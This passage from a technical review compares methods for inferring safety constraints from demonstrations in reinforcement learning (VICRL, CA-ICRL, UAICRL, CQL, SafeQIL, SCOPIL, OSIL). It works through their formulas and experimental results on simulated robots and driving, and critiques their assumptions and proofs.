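The learned costs were nonetheless close to the true ones. Across two grids, two versions of a pole-balancing task and two simulated robots, the mean squared error between the learned and true constraints was 0.02 to 0.08. It was 0.11 to 0.41 for Anwar and colleagues' method, and 0.12 to 0.31 for an imitation method adapted to output a constraint. A more accurate constraint did not always give a better policy. On HalfCheetah, the policy from Anwar and colleagues' method was on average closer to the expert's behaviour, although its constraint had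 seven times the error.

A little randomness in the environment reduced the error on one grid. The error was 0.08 when every move went as intended and 0.02 when one move in ten went astray, because the stray moves took the agent to more places. When half the moves went astray, the error was 0.08 again.

Nobody knows the true limit in the motorway recordings, but the learned limits can be compared. At 20 metres per second, all three methods inferred a gap of 60 to 80 metres between the centres of the cars. At 40 metres per second, the soft-constraint method inferred 125 to 150 metres and the other two 160 to 180. The other two also gave high costs to more of the situations the drivers had been in. Even 125 metres takes more than three seconds to cover at that speed. Recorded drivers often have no reason to follow more closely, so a method can infer a limit from a gap they merely found comfortable.

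### A distribution instead of a single answer

Many constraints can fit the same demonstrations, so Liu and colleagues proposed variational inverse constrained reinforcement learning (VICRL), which learns a distribution over them. For each state and action, a neural network outputs a Beta distribution over the feasibility φ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far the action should be allowed. The Beta distribution's two parameters act like counts of evidence for and against allowing the action. The distribution is wide when the evidence is balanced or scarce.

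Training maximises

average log-likelihood of the demonstrations − KL(learned distribution ‖ prior).

The likelihood is the same maximum-entropy likelihood as before. The KL term measures how far the learned distribution is from a prior, a Beta distribution that the designer chooses. It replaces the penalty on the size of the constraint, and also discourages distributions that are much narrower or wider than the prior. The cost of an action is 1 − φ, where φ is drawn from the learned distribution. Because the policy has to work across many draws, it tends to be cautious.

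Liu and colleagues compared VICRL with MECL, which returns a single constraint, on the two measures that Hugessen and colleagues later used.

| Task | Violation rate, MECL | Violation rate, VICRL | Feasible reward, MECL | Feasible reward, VICRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 40% | 0% | 3,025 | 3,806 |
| Ant | 0% | 2% | 8,546 | 13,670 |
| Pendulum | 73% | 39% | 1.0 | 6.6 |
| Walker | 19% | 7% | 127 | 93 |
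| Swimmer | 88% | 59% | 64 | 191 |
| Driving, speed limit | 31% | 24% | 1.0 | −0.9 |
| Driving, minimum gap | 41% | 31% | 2.2 | 4.6 |

VICRL had the lower violation rate on every task except Ant, where the difference was not significant. It still broke the constraint in more than half the episodes on Swimmer and in about a third on two other tasks. GACL, which adds the penalty directly to the reward, broke the driving limits least, in 14% and 19% of episodes. But its rewards were −19 and −17 because the car often left the road.

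These results concern strictness. Liu and colleagues did not check whether the width of VICRL's distributions matched how often they were wrong.

### Choosing the confidence in advance

Subramanian, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, object that earlier Bayesian methods end up using the average of the distribution, which hides how much evidence there was. Beta(9, 1) and Beta(90, 10) distributions both have an average of 0.9, although the second rests on ten times as much evidence.

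CA-ICRL lets the user choose a confidence level and aims for a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with at least that probability. It treats φ as the share of people who would judge a trajectory safe. A network compares the trajectory with every demonstration and turns the comparisons into the two parameters of a Beta distribution. The method then uses the value that φ exceeds with the chosen probability, rather than the average. At 90% confidence, this value is about 0.77 for Beta(9, 1) and about 0.86 for Beta(90, 10), so more evidence loosens the constraint at the same confidence.

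For a following distance, 90% confidence should mean that the learned gap is at least as long as the true one nine times in ten. (The paper's own driving example has this the wrong way round, with the true gap at least as long as the learned one.)

Subramanian and colleagues used the benchmark's robots, with random noise added to their movements, and repeated each experiment 50 times. At 70% confidence, the violation rate fell below 30% on every robot except the pendulum. They then set the confidence to 80% and trained the Walker on 100, 200 and 300 demonstrations. The violation rate fell below 20% each time, and reward rose with the number of demonstrations. With 150 demonstrations, raising the confidence from 30% to 90% in steps reduced both violations and reward. If the reward is too low at the desired confidence, one can collect more demonstrations or accept less confidence. The method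 is slower than its predecessors because it compares every new trajectory with every demonstration.

A violation rate below 30% does not show that a confidence of 70% is right, however, because the violation rate measures the policy's behaviour, while the confidence is about the constraint. Suppose the true limit is −3 and all 50 runs learn −3.1. If the robot strays past −3 in a tenth of its episodes, the violation rate is only 10%, yet none of the learned constraints is as strict as the true one. The test also does not detect constraints that are too strict. If a user asks for 30% confidence and gets hardly any violations, the policy passes the test, but the constraint is probably stricter than requested.

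Subramanian and colleagues also ran a more direct test. They grouped 500 trajectories, half of them feasible, by the network's predicted feasibility and measured the gap between its confidence and its accuracy in each group. The average gap was smaller for CA-ICRL than for VICRL on four of the five robots, and similar on the fifth, the pendulum.

Even this result holds only when half of the trajectories are feasible. Suppose that exactly 70% of the trajectories given a 0.7 probability of being feasible in the test are feasible. Early in training, when perhaps one trajectory in twenty is feasible, only about 11% of those given the same probability would be.

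### Noise in the world and gaps in the data

A learner may be unsure where the limit is because it has seen too few demonstrations. It may also know the limit exactly and still cross it because a gust of wind pushes it over. More demonstrations help only with the first problem. Xu and Liu (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Constraint Inference in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, treat the two problems separately in a method called UAICRL.

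To handle the noise, they apply the budget to the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average cost over the worst outcomes. An ordinary soft constraint applies it to the average cost over all outcomes. The earlier policy, which collides in one run out of ten, has an average cost of 0.1. The worst quarter of its runs contains all the collisions, so the average cost there is 0.4. A budget of 0.1 would therefore allow this policy under the ordinary constraint but reject it under the CVaR constraint.

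To test this part alone, Xu and Liu gave the agents the true constraint. In most cases, the version that used CVaR had fewer violations than the version that used an average, though it was sometimes too cautious to earn much reward. On a grid, it took a wider path around the forbidden cells. Using CVaR keeps the agent a margin away from the limit but does not change the estimate of the limit.

To fill gaps in the data, they train one generative model on the expert's trajectories and another on the learner's, and use both to produce extra examples for the constraint network. On a grid, this permitted some of the harmless cells that Anwar and colleagues' method had forbidden. But the generator of "expert" trajectories is rewarded for ending where a demonstration ended. In the two-route example, route A ends there too, so the labels are reliable only if the generator stays close to the recorded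 routes.

Xu and Liu then tested the full method on three grids in which the environment replaced 1% of the agent's actions with random ones. UAICRL's violation rates were 13%, 9% and 34%, compared with 35%, 33% and 45% for VICRL. When the environment replaced 0.1% of actions instead, UAICRL's rates were 9%, 7% and 38%. The rate on the third grid did not fall, so random actions can't be the main reason for the violations there, and the inferred constraint was probably too loose.

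### Asking for the most useful demonstration

The active method of Qiu and colleagues collects demonstrations where its Gaussian process is uncertain. It draws several plausible boundaries and finds the point on each where the model is least certain. It then picks a start and a goal on either side of that point, so that the expert's shortest allowed path has to touch the boundary and shows where it is.

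In tests with a simulated vehicle that steers like a unicycle, the active method misclassified 1, 0 and 11 of the 2,500 positions checked for each of three obstacle shapes, while requests with random starts and goals misclassified 53, 22 and 127. For a simulated quadcopter, the error was 0.8% with the active method and 5.8% with random requests. Most of the random method's errors were close to the obstacles' edges, where an error matters most to a robot that takes the shortest path.

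Qiu and colleagues describe the data set as substantially smaller than other methods need, but they don't report how many demonstrations were saved. They measured higher accuracy after the same number of rounds. The requests carry some risk, because the algorithm accepts a start or goal that it rates only 55% likely to be safe, or 30% for one kind of start. A person who knows the constraint can refuse such a request.

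### What the confidence takes for granted

Any estimate of confidence in an inferred constraint assumes a model of the expert, a reward and a prior. The two-route example shows how much each assumption matters. The probability that the cell on route A is forbidden starts at a prior value, and Bayes' rule updates it each time the expert takes route B. As before, β measures how closely the expert maximises reward.

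| Assumptions | After 1 demonstration | After 10 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Prior 50%, β = 1 | 79% | over 99.99% |
| Prior 1%, β = 1 | 4% | 99.98% |
| Prior 1%, β = 0.1 | 2% | 95% |
| Prior 1%, β = 1, and route A really pays 0 | 1% | 19% |

The prior matters a lot after one demonstration and very little after ten. An error in the reward is more harmful. If route A has a toll that the learner doesn't know about, the learner will be 99.98% sure that route A is banned after ten trips, when the correct figure is 19%. Further trips will only make it more sure, because each one reflects the same preference for avoiding the toll.

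The same goes for the Beta distributions. Suppose the expert has taken an action eight times. With a flat prior, we can be 90% confident that φ is at least 0.77. With a prior that treats most actions as unsafe (parameters 1 and 9), that bound is 0.35. After 98 examples the two bounds are 0.98 and 0.88, so the prior matters less as examples accumulate. But VICRL applies its prior only at the states and actions in its data. Everywhere else, the stated uncertainty depends on how the neural network extrapolates, and the previous section showed that the demonstrations leave the constraint open there.

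Subramanian and colleagues list a known reward and an infallible expert among their method's assumptions, and say it cannot guarantee a policy without violations. Liu and colleagues tested a fallible expert in the Half Cheetah experiment that Hugessen and colleagues later repeated, using random actions to produce the bad demonstrations. Violations rose and rewards fell as the share of bad demonstrations grew. The most robust method was MECL, which does not model uncertainty, so modelling uncertainty did not protect VICRL from bad data. VICRL's distribution covers only constraints that would explain the demonstrations if the expert were careful.

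An overly careful expert causes the opposite error. Xu and Liu point out that people often avoid risk by keeping a margin from a hazard in case something goes wrong. If the learner assumes that the expert cares only about average outcomes, it will mistake the edge of that margin for the limit.

The Gaussian process has a similar weakness. Qiu and colleagues compute its uncertainty at a point from the distance to places where an expert seemed to touch the boundary. Once the model's settings are fixed, the formula uses only the locations of those contacts, not what the expert did there. If a demonstrator swerves for no reason and the algorithm mistakes the swerve for a contact, the computed uncertainty falls as much as it would for a real wall, and the algorithm will direct its next request elsewhere.

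## How can a value function be regularised to keep an agent safe?

The methods described so far infer a constraint, and its strictness then has to be chosen. Value regularisation changes the Q-values directly, without a constraint. The idea comes from offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and cannot try actions itself.

### Lowering the value of untried actions

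Q-learning fits Q(s, a) to a target made of one step's reward plus the discounted value of what comes next,

target = r(s, a) + γ Q(s′, a′),

where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action that the current policy would take there. The recordings may never show a′ in that state. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the network's guess for such an action can be far too high, and that the policy drifts towards these guesses because it maximises Q. An agent that acts in the world would try the action and correct the mistake, but an offline agent can't.

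Their method, conservative Q-learning (CQL), adds a penalty to the training loss:

α × (average Q of the actions the policy prefers − average Q of the recorded actions).

If the values are stored in a table and there is no sampling error, each update sets Q(s, a) to

target − α × (policy's frequency of a / recorded frequency of a − 1).

Suppose the policy splits evenly between two actions recorded 10% and 90% of the time. The update lowers the rare action's value by 4α and raises the common one's by 0.44α, so the policy's average value falls by about 1.8α. Kumar and colleagues prove that, for a large enough α, the policy's estimated value in every recorded state is at most its true value, although individual Q-values may still be too high.

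The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that the penalty mostly lowers the values of unrecorded actions, because training also fits the values of recorded actions to the ordinary target. In the two-route example, if the recordings show only route B, nothing counteracts the penalty on route A, and its value falls until the policy stops choosing it. CQL would do the same to a harmless third route that was missing from the recordings, because the penalty depends on which actions were recorded, not on whether they are dangerous.

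This caution can be excessive. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) mixed expert and random recordings for two simulated robots and found that CQL did worse as the random share grew. One reason may be that, under the formula, a policy that always takes the best action has its value lowered by 9α if that action makes up only 10% of the recordings.

CQL also lowers values only in recorded states. Kumar and colleagues point out that offline training never uses the value of an unrecorded state, but the trained policy may reach one.

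Inverse soft Q-learning is an imitation method that does not need the task reward. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021) show in *IQ-Learn* that a single Q-function can replace both the reward and the policy in the inverse reinforcement learning game. With an entropy bonus, the best policy takes each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)), so Q determines the policy. Q also determines the reward, because rearranging Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γV(s′) gives r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γV(s′), where γ is the discount factor and V(s′) is the value of the next state. If γ is 0.99 and an action with a Q-value of 6 leads to a state worth 5, the implied reward is 6 − 4.95 = 1.05. Training raises these implied rewards on the expert's steps and lowers the value of the starting states. Garg and colleagues also show that CQL is a special case of their framework.

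### A penalty for unfamiliar states

SafeQIL (Papadopoulos and Vouros, February 2026) also relies on the link between Q-values and action probabilities. It keeps Q-values low outside the support and high on the expert's steps, so that the demonstrations become likely. Unlike IQ-Learn, it is given the task reward, and unlike CQL, it lets the learner act in the environment.

Papadopoulos and Vouros object to methods that judge a whole trajectory at once. Anwar and colleagues, for example, multiply the network's outputs along the trajectory. If 99 steps each score 0.99 and one scores 0.05, the product is about 0.02, so a single doubtful step makes the entire trajectory score as unsafe, and the learner gets little credit for returning to safety. SafeQIL instead scores each step separately.

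The score comes from a discriminator φ(s), a small neural network that estimates the probability that a state came from the demonstrations rather than from the learner. Because its input does not include the action, it cannot detect a forbidden action, such as excessive motor torque, unless that action leads to unusual states.

The safety reward is log φ(s), which is 0 when the discriminator is certain that a state came from the demonstrations and increasingly negative as it becomes certain of the opposite. SafeQIL blends this with the task reward r:

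R = φ(s) × r(s, a) + (1 − φ(s)) × log φ(s).

An unfamiliar state therefore adds a penalty and removes most of the task reward. The table shows the result for a step with a task reward of 1. Its second column is calculated for the best possible discriminator, which outputs the expert's share of the visits to a state when trained on equal numbers of states from both sources.

| Discriminator output | Learner's visits per expert visit | Safety reward | Blended reward |
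|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.11 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.15 |
| 0.2 | 4 | −1.61 | −1.09 |
| 0.05 | 19 | −3.00 | −2.80 |

Rewarding each step separately encourages the agent to return after leaving the support. If the reward is −1.61 for every step outside the support and the discount is 0.99, staying outside forever has a value of −161. Returning after two steps to a supported state with a value of 10 has a value of about 6.6.

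### The loss and the training loop

SafeQIL also puts an upper bound on the Q-values of unfamiliar states. For each of the learner's states, it looks up the nearest demonstrated state and computes

b = r* + γ Q(s*′, a*′),

where r* is the task reward that the expert received there, and s*′ and a*′ are the expert's next state and next action. The loss for training the Q-function has four terms.

| Step comes from | Weight | What the term does |
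|---|---|---|
| Learner | 1 − φ | Pulls Q down to b if Q is above b, and does nothing otherwise |
| Learner | 1 − φ | Fits Q to log φ + γ Q(s′, a′) |
| Learner | φ | Fits Q to r + γ Q(s′, a′), with an entropy bonus |
| Expert | 1 | Fits Q to r + γ Q(s′, a′), with the expert's recorded next action |

All four terms are squared errors. Suppose the discriminator outputs 0.2 for one of the learner's states and the current Q-value is 8. The nearest demonstration has a reward of 1 and a next value of 5, so with a discount of 0.99 the bound is 1 + 4.95 = 5.95. The Q-value exceeds it by 2.05, and the first term adds 0.8 × 2.05² ≈ 3.4 to the loss, which pushes the Q-value down.

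How far the value falls also depends on the other terms. Suppose the learner's own step earned a task reward of 1 and led to a state worth 8. The second term then has a target of −1.61 + 7.92 = 6.31, and the third, ignoring entropy, has a target of 8.92. With weights of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2, the loss is lowest when the value is about 6.44, which is above its supposed upper bound. Without the first term, the value would settle at 6.83, and an ordinary algorithm would raise it to 8.92, so in this case most of the reduction comes from the safety reward. In one of their tests, Papadopoulos and Vouros found that removing the bound made the cost vary more between runs but did not raise its average.

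The weights of the second and third terms add up to 1, so together these terms fit Q to the blended reward plus γ Q(s′, a′). At a discriminator output of 0.2, this target is −1.09 + 7.92 = 6.83, as before. This half of SafeQIL is therefore a reward correction of the kind that Hugessen and colleagues use, with a discriminator supplying the penalty. SafeQIL adds the bound and the fourth term.

Training runs in a single loop. The learner takes a step in the environment and stores it in a buffer. The algorithm then draws 256 steps from the buffer and 256 from the demonstrations, finds the nearest demonstration for each of the learner's states, and updates the discriminator. Next, it updates two copies of the Q-function, using the lower of their estimates in the targets to avoid overestimation. Finally, it updates the policy and the weight of the entropy bonus with soft actor-critic (SAC). One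 run takes a million steps, the first 10,000 of which fill the buffer.

Papadopoulos and Vouros derive the loss from an objective that maximises the sum of the Q-values on the expert's steps, but the fourth term of the loss only fits those Q-values to the recorded rewards. The change is probably an improvement, because an action's probability depends on how its Q-value compares with those of the other actions in the same state, and the derivation leaves out this comparison. For example, adding 10 to every Q-value in a demonstrated state would increase the derived objective without changing the policy.

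### Does the bound follow from the theorem?

Papadopoulos and Vouros justify the bound with a theorem. It assumes that the safety judgement is always exactly 0 or 1, that the safety reward is never positive, and that the task reward is never negative. Under any policy, the Q-value of an action in an unsupported state is then at most

the minimum of Q over the demonstrated steps.

The theorem is ambiguous about which steps the minimum covers. The formula includes all of them, but the accompanying text refers to the closest demonstrated states that the agent can reach.

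Suppose an unsupported state has a safety reward of −1, and the agent can step from it into a demonstrated state worth 10. Another demonstrated state, perhaps the last one in a recording, is worth only 1 because a single reward remains. With a discount factor of 0.99, the unsupported state is worth −1 + 0.99 × 10 = 8.9. This is above 1, so the theorem is false if the bound is the minimum value over all demonstrations. If the bound is the value of the nearby demonstrated state, it holds here because 8.9 is below 10.

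The last step of the proof is wrong. The proof correctly shows that the agent's immediate reward in an unsupported state is no higher than any demonstrated reward. It then assumes that the agent's future rewards are worth no more than those of the least valuable demonstration, although the agent's next state may be much better.

Enforcing the global version would also remove much of the incentive to recover that the method is meant to give the learner. It would cap the value of every unsupported state at 1, whether the agent could return to safety in one step or not at all. The algorithm uses the nearest state instead.

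Even the local version can fail. Suppose the demonstrated state nearest to an unsupported state is worth 5, but the agent can reach another demonstrated state worth 10 by taking two steps outside the support. The unsupported state is then worth −1 − 0.99 + 9.8 ≈ 7.8, which is more than 5. The bound cuts off the value of this shortcut, which is useful if the shortcut is dangerous but otherwise needlessly discourages the agent from taking it.

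The proof also assumes that once the learner is back in a supported state, it can do no better than the expert did from there. That assumption can fail, because a trained policy that never leaves the supported states can easily be faster than a person steering by keyboard. The bound can also fail when task rewards are negative. If the nearby state is worth −10 and the safety reward is −0.01, the unsupported state is worth −9.91, which is above the bound. Papadopoulos and Vouros say they assume non-negative rewards without loss of generality, but some task rewards in their experiments are negative.

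They also say that the inequality is not guaranteed when the safety judgement is a probability, as it is in SafeQIL. The theorem therefore motivates the bound but doesn't prove that the trained agent satisfies it.

### Which demonstration is nearest?

The algorithm compares states by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. According to the printed formula and the sentence introducing it, the algorithm picks the demonstrated state that minimises this similarity, which would be the least similar one. Papadopoulos and Vouros call the result the closest state, so they probably meant to maximise the similarity or to minimise the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the similarity. Anyone reimplementing the method from the paper should check the formula against the published code.

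Even with the sign corrected, cosine similarity is an odd way to compare physical states, because it ignores magnitude. Suppose a car's state consists of its distance from an obstacle in metres and its speed in metres per second. A car 2 metres away at 1 metre per second has a similarity of exactly 1 with a car 20 metres away at 10 metres per second, but only 0.98 with a car 4 metres away at 1 metre per second. The first car's bound would therefore come from the faster, more distant car. Papadopoulos and Vouros list the simplicity of this look-up among the method's limitations and propose learning a better representation of states.

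### Does this avoid ambiguity and calibration?

Papadopoulos and Vouros write that regularising the value function "sidesteps the ambiguity and calibration issues inherent in constraint identification". This is true in a narrow sense: SafeQIL outputs no constraint, so nobody has to choose among the several that fit the demonstrations, and it needs neither a budget nor a multiplier.

However, the learner still has to act in places where the demonstrations give no information. In the three-cell corridor, SafeQIL's discriminator penalises all three cells because the learner visits them and the expert does not. It penalises safe and dangerous states alike if the expert never visited them. In effect, the method always assumes the strictest of the seven explanations for the expert's detour and enforces it with a finite penalty. That may be a reasonable default when an accident would be very harmful,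 but the demonstrations do not show that the assumption is correct.

The penalty is finite, so a large enough reward can outweigh it. Suppose the two routes give rewards only at the goal, and ignore discounting, the bound and the fourth term. Route A's reward is 1 higher than route B's, so the learner avoids route A only if the penalty in the forbidden cell, (1 − φ) × (−log φ), exceeds 1, which requires an output below about 0.26. If all rewards are multiplied by 10, which should not affect safety, the penalty must exceed 10 and the output must fall below 0.00005. A constrained solver would raise its multiplier to compensate. The bound does scale with the rewards, because it is computed from them, but the worked update showed that it is only one of several influences on the Q-value.

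Strictness also depends on how quickly the discriminator's output falls as a state moves away from the recordings. A gradient penalty, an extra term in the discriminator's loss, controls this by pushing the slope of the output towards 1 at points between the expert's states and the learner's. A strong penalty makes the output change gradually, while a weak one lets it change sharply near the recorded states. The penalty plays much the same role as the distance threshold in Peng and Billard's method.

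Papadopoulos and Vouros found the weight of this penalty to be the most critical setting and tuned it separately for each case, trying values from 0.0001 to 0.05. With 40 demonstrations, they used 0.01 for navigating to a goal and 0.0005 for pressing buttons. For navigation, they used 0.05 with 80 demonstrations and 0.0005 with 160. These values give little guidance on choosing the weight for a new task.

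They also tuned SafeQIL's settings to improve the trade-off between reward and measured safety cost, although the algorithm doesn't use that cost during training. They tuned the competing methods in the same way, so the comparison may still be fair. However, calibration has moved from the algorithm to the tuning. The tuning relies on cost measurements that the method is supposed to do without, so someone with only safe recordings could not repeat the procedure.

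Papadopoulos and Vouros warn that their discriminator may be miscalibrated far from the demonstrations, which can make the agent too cautious or not cautious enough.

### When the learner matches the expert

The discriminator measures how often the expert visits a state relative to the learner, not whether the expert ever visited it. If the learner comes to behave exactly like the expert, their states are indistinguishable, and the optimal discriminator outputs one half everywhere.

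A step with a task reward of 1 then has a blended reward of 0.5 − 0.35 = 0.15, even though the learner is doing exactly what the expert did. Any step with a task reward below 0.69 has a negative blended reward. The fourth term of the loss, however, fits the step with a task reward of 1 to that full reward. If the two terms have equally strong effects, the fitted reward averages about 0.58. With a reward of 1 at every step and a discount of 0.99, the true value is 100, but the estimate would settle near 58.

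If episodes have a fixed length, halving every reward and subtracting a constant doesn't change which policy is best. The subtraction can matter when episodes end early, because a small penalty at every step gives the agent a reason to finish quickly, whether by reaching the goal or by failing.

The discriminator also discourages the learner from improving on the expert inside the safe region. If the learner visits a demonstrated state with a reward of 1 twice as often as the expert did, the best discriminator's output there falls to one third, and the blended reward drops from 0.15 to −0.40. SafeQIL therefore penalises the extra visits as if they were dangerous, although the state is as safe as before. For the same reason, an output of 0.2 can belong to a state that the expert visited a quarter as often as the learner.

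In practice the output will settle at one half slowly, because the buffer can hold a million steps and so keeps everything from the run, including the learner's poor early behaviour. If the expert's typical states are a fifth as common in the buffer as in the demonstrations, the output there is 0.83 and the penalty is only 0.03 per step. As the learner improves and fills the buffer with expert-like states, the penalty on those states grows towards 0.35. The reward therefore changes during training, as in other methods that retrain a classifier alongside the policy.

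This also qualifies the paper's statement that SafeQIL can reduce to ordinary SAC if all states belong to the distribution of the demonstrations. That would require the discriminator to output 1 everywhere, but a trained discriminator outputs 1 only in states that the expert visits and the learner doesn't. The learner staying within that distribution would therefore not be enough to reduce SafeQIL to SAC.

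### Staying close to the expert's actions

A year earlier, the same two researchers had used a different kind of regularisation. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* presents SCOPIL, which also learns no cost function but does keep a Lagrange multiplier. It solves

maximise R(π) plus an entropy bonus, subject to D(expert, π) ≤ δ,

where D measures how far the policy is from the expert. In practice, D is the average of −log π(a|s) over the demonstrated steps, which is the usual loss in behaviour cloning. The constraint therefore says that the policy must copy the expert well enough, and δ sets how well. With nine possible actions, a policy that chooses at random has a D of 2.2. A limit of 0.5 would require it to give the expert's actions a probability of about 61%.

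The method uses dual gradient descent to adjust the multiplier during training, as other constrained solvers do. It also includes an entropy bonus in the constraint to reduce the usual oscillations.

The tests of SCOPIL used a simulated marble maze, in which the player tilts a board to roll a ball into a hole. The ball had to stay above a line and outside a circle. The learner had recordings of 40 games. The figures below are averages over ten training runs.

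| Method | Violations per game | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| SCOPIL | 0.09 | −13.5 |
| Anwar and colleagues' method | 1.54 | −11.9 |
| SAC without any constraint | 1.99 | −11.3 |

SCOPIL had far fewer violations and slightly less reward. It trained for one million steps, while the method of Anwar and colleagues trained for eight million. In a harder maze with seven circles and two lines, SCOPIL averaged 1.7 violations per game, with large differences between runs. The researchers did not run the other methods in this maze.

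Ablation tests suggest that the multiplier was not the main reason for SCOPIL's success. Fixing it at 1.05 gave 0.15 violations per game instead of 0.09, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. Replacing SAC with proximal policy optimisation, which the method of Anwar and colleagues uses, gave 0.72. Some of the gap between SCOPIL and that method may therefore come from the reinforcement learning algorithm. Hugessen and colleagues raised the same possibility about their own results.

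Removing the entropy bonus from the constraint cut violations to 0.04 per game, the lowest of all. But when the ball started from new positions, this version tended to steer it away from the hole. It had copied the recordings more closely and learned less about the task.

SCOPIL's constraint applies only to actions in recorded states, as CQL's penalty does. At the fork in the two-route example, it makes turning towards route A unlikely, but if a slip takes the agent into an unrecorded state, the agent has only the task reward to guide it. SafeQIL instead lowers the values of unrecorded states, and Q-learning passes the lower values back to the fork. SCOPIL also copies the expert's harmless habits along with the careful ones, because they aren't distinguished in D. Its δ sets how strict the constraint is, much as a budget would. A tight δ keeps the agent close to the expert's performance,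 while a loose one allows more reward and more danger.

### Learning offline from bad examples

SCOPIL and SafeQIL both need to practise in the environment, and both assume that the recordings are safe. *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) drops both requirements. It learns only from recordings, without acting in the environment, and the recordings have no reward or cost labels. All of them show the task done well, but a large set varies in how safe the behaviour is, and a small "non-preferred" set shows clearly unsafe behaviour, such as driving through red lights.

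OSIL first trains a cost model, a neural network that gives each state and action a cost between 0 and 1. It takes a short piece of an unsafe recording and a piece of a mixed one, five steps long in most tests, and adds up the predicted costs of each. The model's probability that the unsafe piece costs more is

exp(C₁) / (exp(C₁) + exp(C₂)),

where C₁ is the total for the unsafe piece and C₂ the total for the mixed one. Totals of 2 and 1 give 73%. Training raises this probability for every pair, even though some of the mixed recordings are themselves unsafe. Burnwal and colleagues argue that this works because the mixed recordings cost less on average. A second term in the loss makes the network represent steps from the same piece similarly, and removing it led to less safe policies on most tasks.

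The formula depends only on the difference between the totals. Adding 0.1 to the cost of every step would change nothing, so the model learns which behaviour is worse but not how much cost is acceptable. Each label also applies to a whole recording, so if every unsafe recording passes through all three cells of the corridor, the model cannot identify the dangerous cell unless some of the mixed recordings enter the first or last cell and stay safe.

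OSIL then learns a critic that predicts future cost, and trains the policy to minimise

behaviour cloning loss on the mixed recordings + α × predicted future cost.

This is like CQL's combination with the roles changed, since cloning keeps the agent near the data and a value function steers it away from the bad part. The justification is that the policy's return is at least that of the recorded behaviour minus 2ε√D/(1 − γ), where D is now the largest KL divergence between the policy and the recorded behaviour in any state, and ε is the largest gain or loss in reward from a single change of action. The bound is loose, allowing a loss of 20ε with a discount of 0.99 and a D of only 0.01. The algorithm also minimises the average divergence, while the bound depends on the largest.

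The price α adjusts itself. It equals a constant divided by the average of

exp(cost of the recorded action − cost of the policy's action).

If the policy's actions have a cost 1 higher than the recorded actions, α is 2.7 times the constant, and if their cost is 1 lower, α is 0.37 times the constant. α resembles a Lagrange multiplier, except that it depends on how the policy's cost compares with that of the recordings rather than with a budget. Burnwal and colleagues start from a constrained problem with a budget, but the budget does not appear in the final loss.

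The constant α therefore sets how strictly the policy avoids costly actions. Suppose 60% of the mixed recordings take route A, which has a cost of 1, and α is held fixed. Cloning alone would take route A 60% of the time. The best policy takes it 37% of the time at α = 1 and about 6% at α = 10. No finite α reduces this to zero, because the cloning loss keeps the probability of every recorded action above zero. Burnwal and colleagues used constants of 0.01 and 0.005, which are larger in effect than they look because predicted future costs can reach 100 at a discount of 0.99.

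OSIL was tested on six simulated tasks, three with a speed limit and three with hazards to avoid, using 50 unsafe recordings for each. Averaged over the six, its reported advantage over the best alternative was nearly 2.8 times. It was about as safe as a reference method that had the true rewards and costs. SafeDICE, a 2023 method for the same kind of data, did no better than plain cloning on most tasks, perhaps because it assumes every mixed recording is either clearly safe or clearly unsafe, and many fell in between.

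OSIL did worse with fewer unsafe recordings, though it still beat the alternatives with only five. It also stayed ahead when the researchers replaced 20% of the unsafe recordings with ordinary ones. OSIL and every other method they tried failed when the robot in the unsafe recordings also did the task badly. A robot can do a task badly in many ways, such as standing still, circling or going the wrong way, and a small set of examples covers too few of them to distinguish incompetence from danger.

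Two related methods also learn from bad examples. *UNIQ* (Hoang, Mai and Varakantham, 2024) adapts inverse Q-learning so that the learner maximises its statistical distance from undesirable behaviour instead of minimising its distance from an expert. It also uses unlabelled recordings. *SafeMIL* (2025) likewise combines a few non-preferred recordings with many unlabelled ones. All of these methods depend on someone having recorded the dangerous behaviour, and Burnwal and colleagues warn that the agent may fail to avoid any kind of danger missing from those recordings.

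## Which approach was safer when they were tested side by side?

The main evidence comes from the experiments Papadopoulos and Vouros ran when they introduced SafeQIL. SafeQIL had a clearly lower cost than the strongest constraint-inference method on one of four tasks and a clearly higher cost on another. On the other two, the results varied too much between runs to tell which method had the lower cost.

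### Four tasks and eight sets of results

The tasks come from Safety-Gymnasium. In PointGoal, a simple robot drives to a goal past several obstacles. In PointCircle, the same robot earns reward by circling and must stay inside boundaries. In CarButton and CarPush, a car-like robot presses buttons or pushes a box among hazards. The learners had 40 human demonstrations of each task, none of which violated the safety constraints.

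Papadopoulos and Vouros compared SafeQIL with two methods that infer a constraint: the neural method of Anwar and colleagues, and VICRL, which learns a distribution over constraints. They also included generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains the learner on a discriminator's score instead of the task reward. Two ordinary algorithms, SAC and PPO, maximised the task reward with no constraint. They trained each method three times with different random seeds, then evaluated it over 40 episodes.

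Each cell below gives the average reward, then the average cost with its standard deviation over the three runs. Anwar and colleagues' method appears twice because it ran with two sets of settings, one short (about half a million training steps) and one long (three million).

| Method | PointGoal | PointCircle | CarButton | CarPush |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeQIL | 5.3 / 34.2 ± 2.7 | 27.1 / 29.3 ± 8.4 | −3.8 / 70.1 ± 73.0 | −0.6 / 57.2 ± 30.0 |
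| VICRL | 21.9 / 63.0 ± 10.8 | 26.3 / 5.5 ± 0.8 | −14.1 / 34.7 ± 23.4 | −9.1 / 55.8 ± 71.5 |
| Anwar and colleagues, short | 23.2 / 62.6 ± 9.9 | 28.4 / 177.9 ± 6.7 | 0.3 / 222.0 ± 173.6 | 0.0 / 203.1 ± 37.2 |
| Anwar and colleagues, long | −0.5 / 42.8 ± 35.4 | 8.2 / 34.1 ± 16.7 | −15.8 / 145.9 ± 23.5 | 1.2 / 178.8 ± 60.7 |
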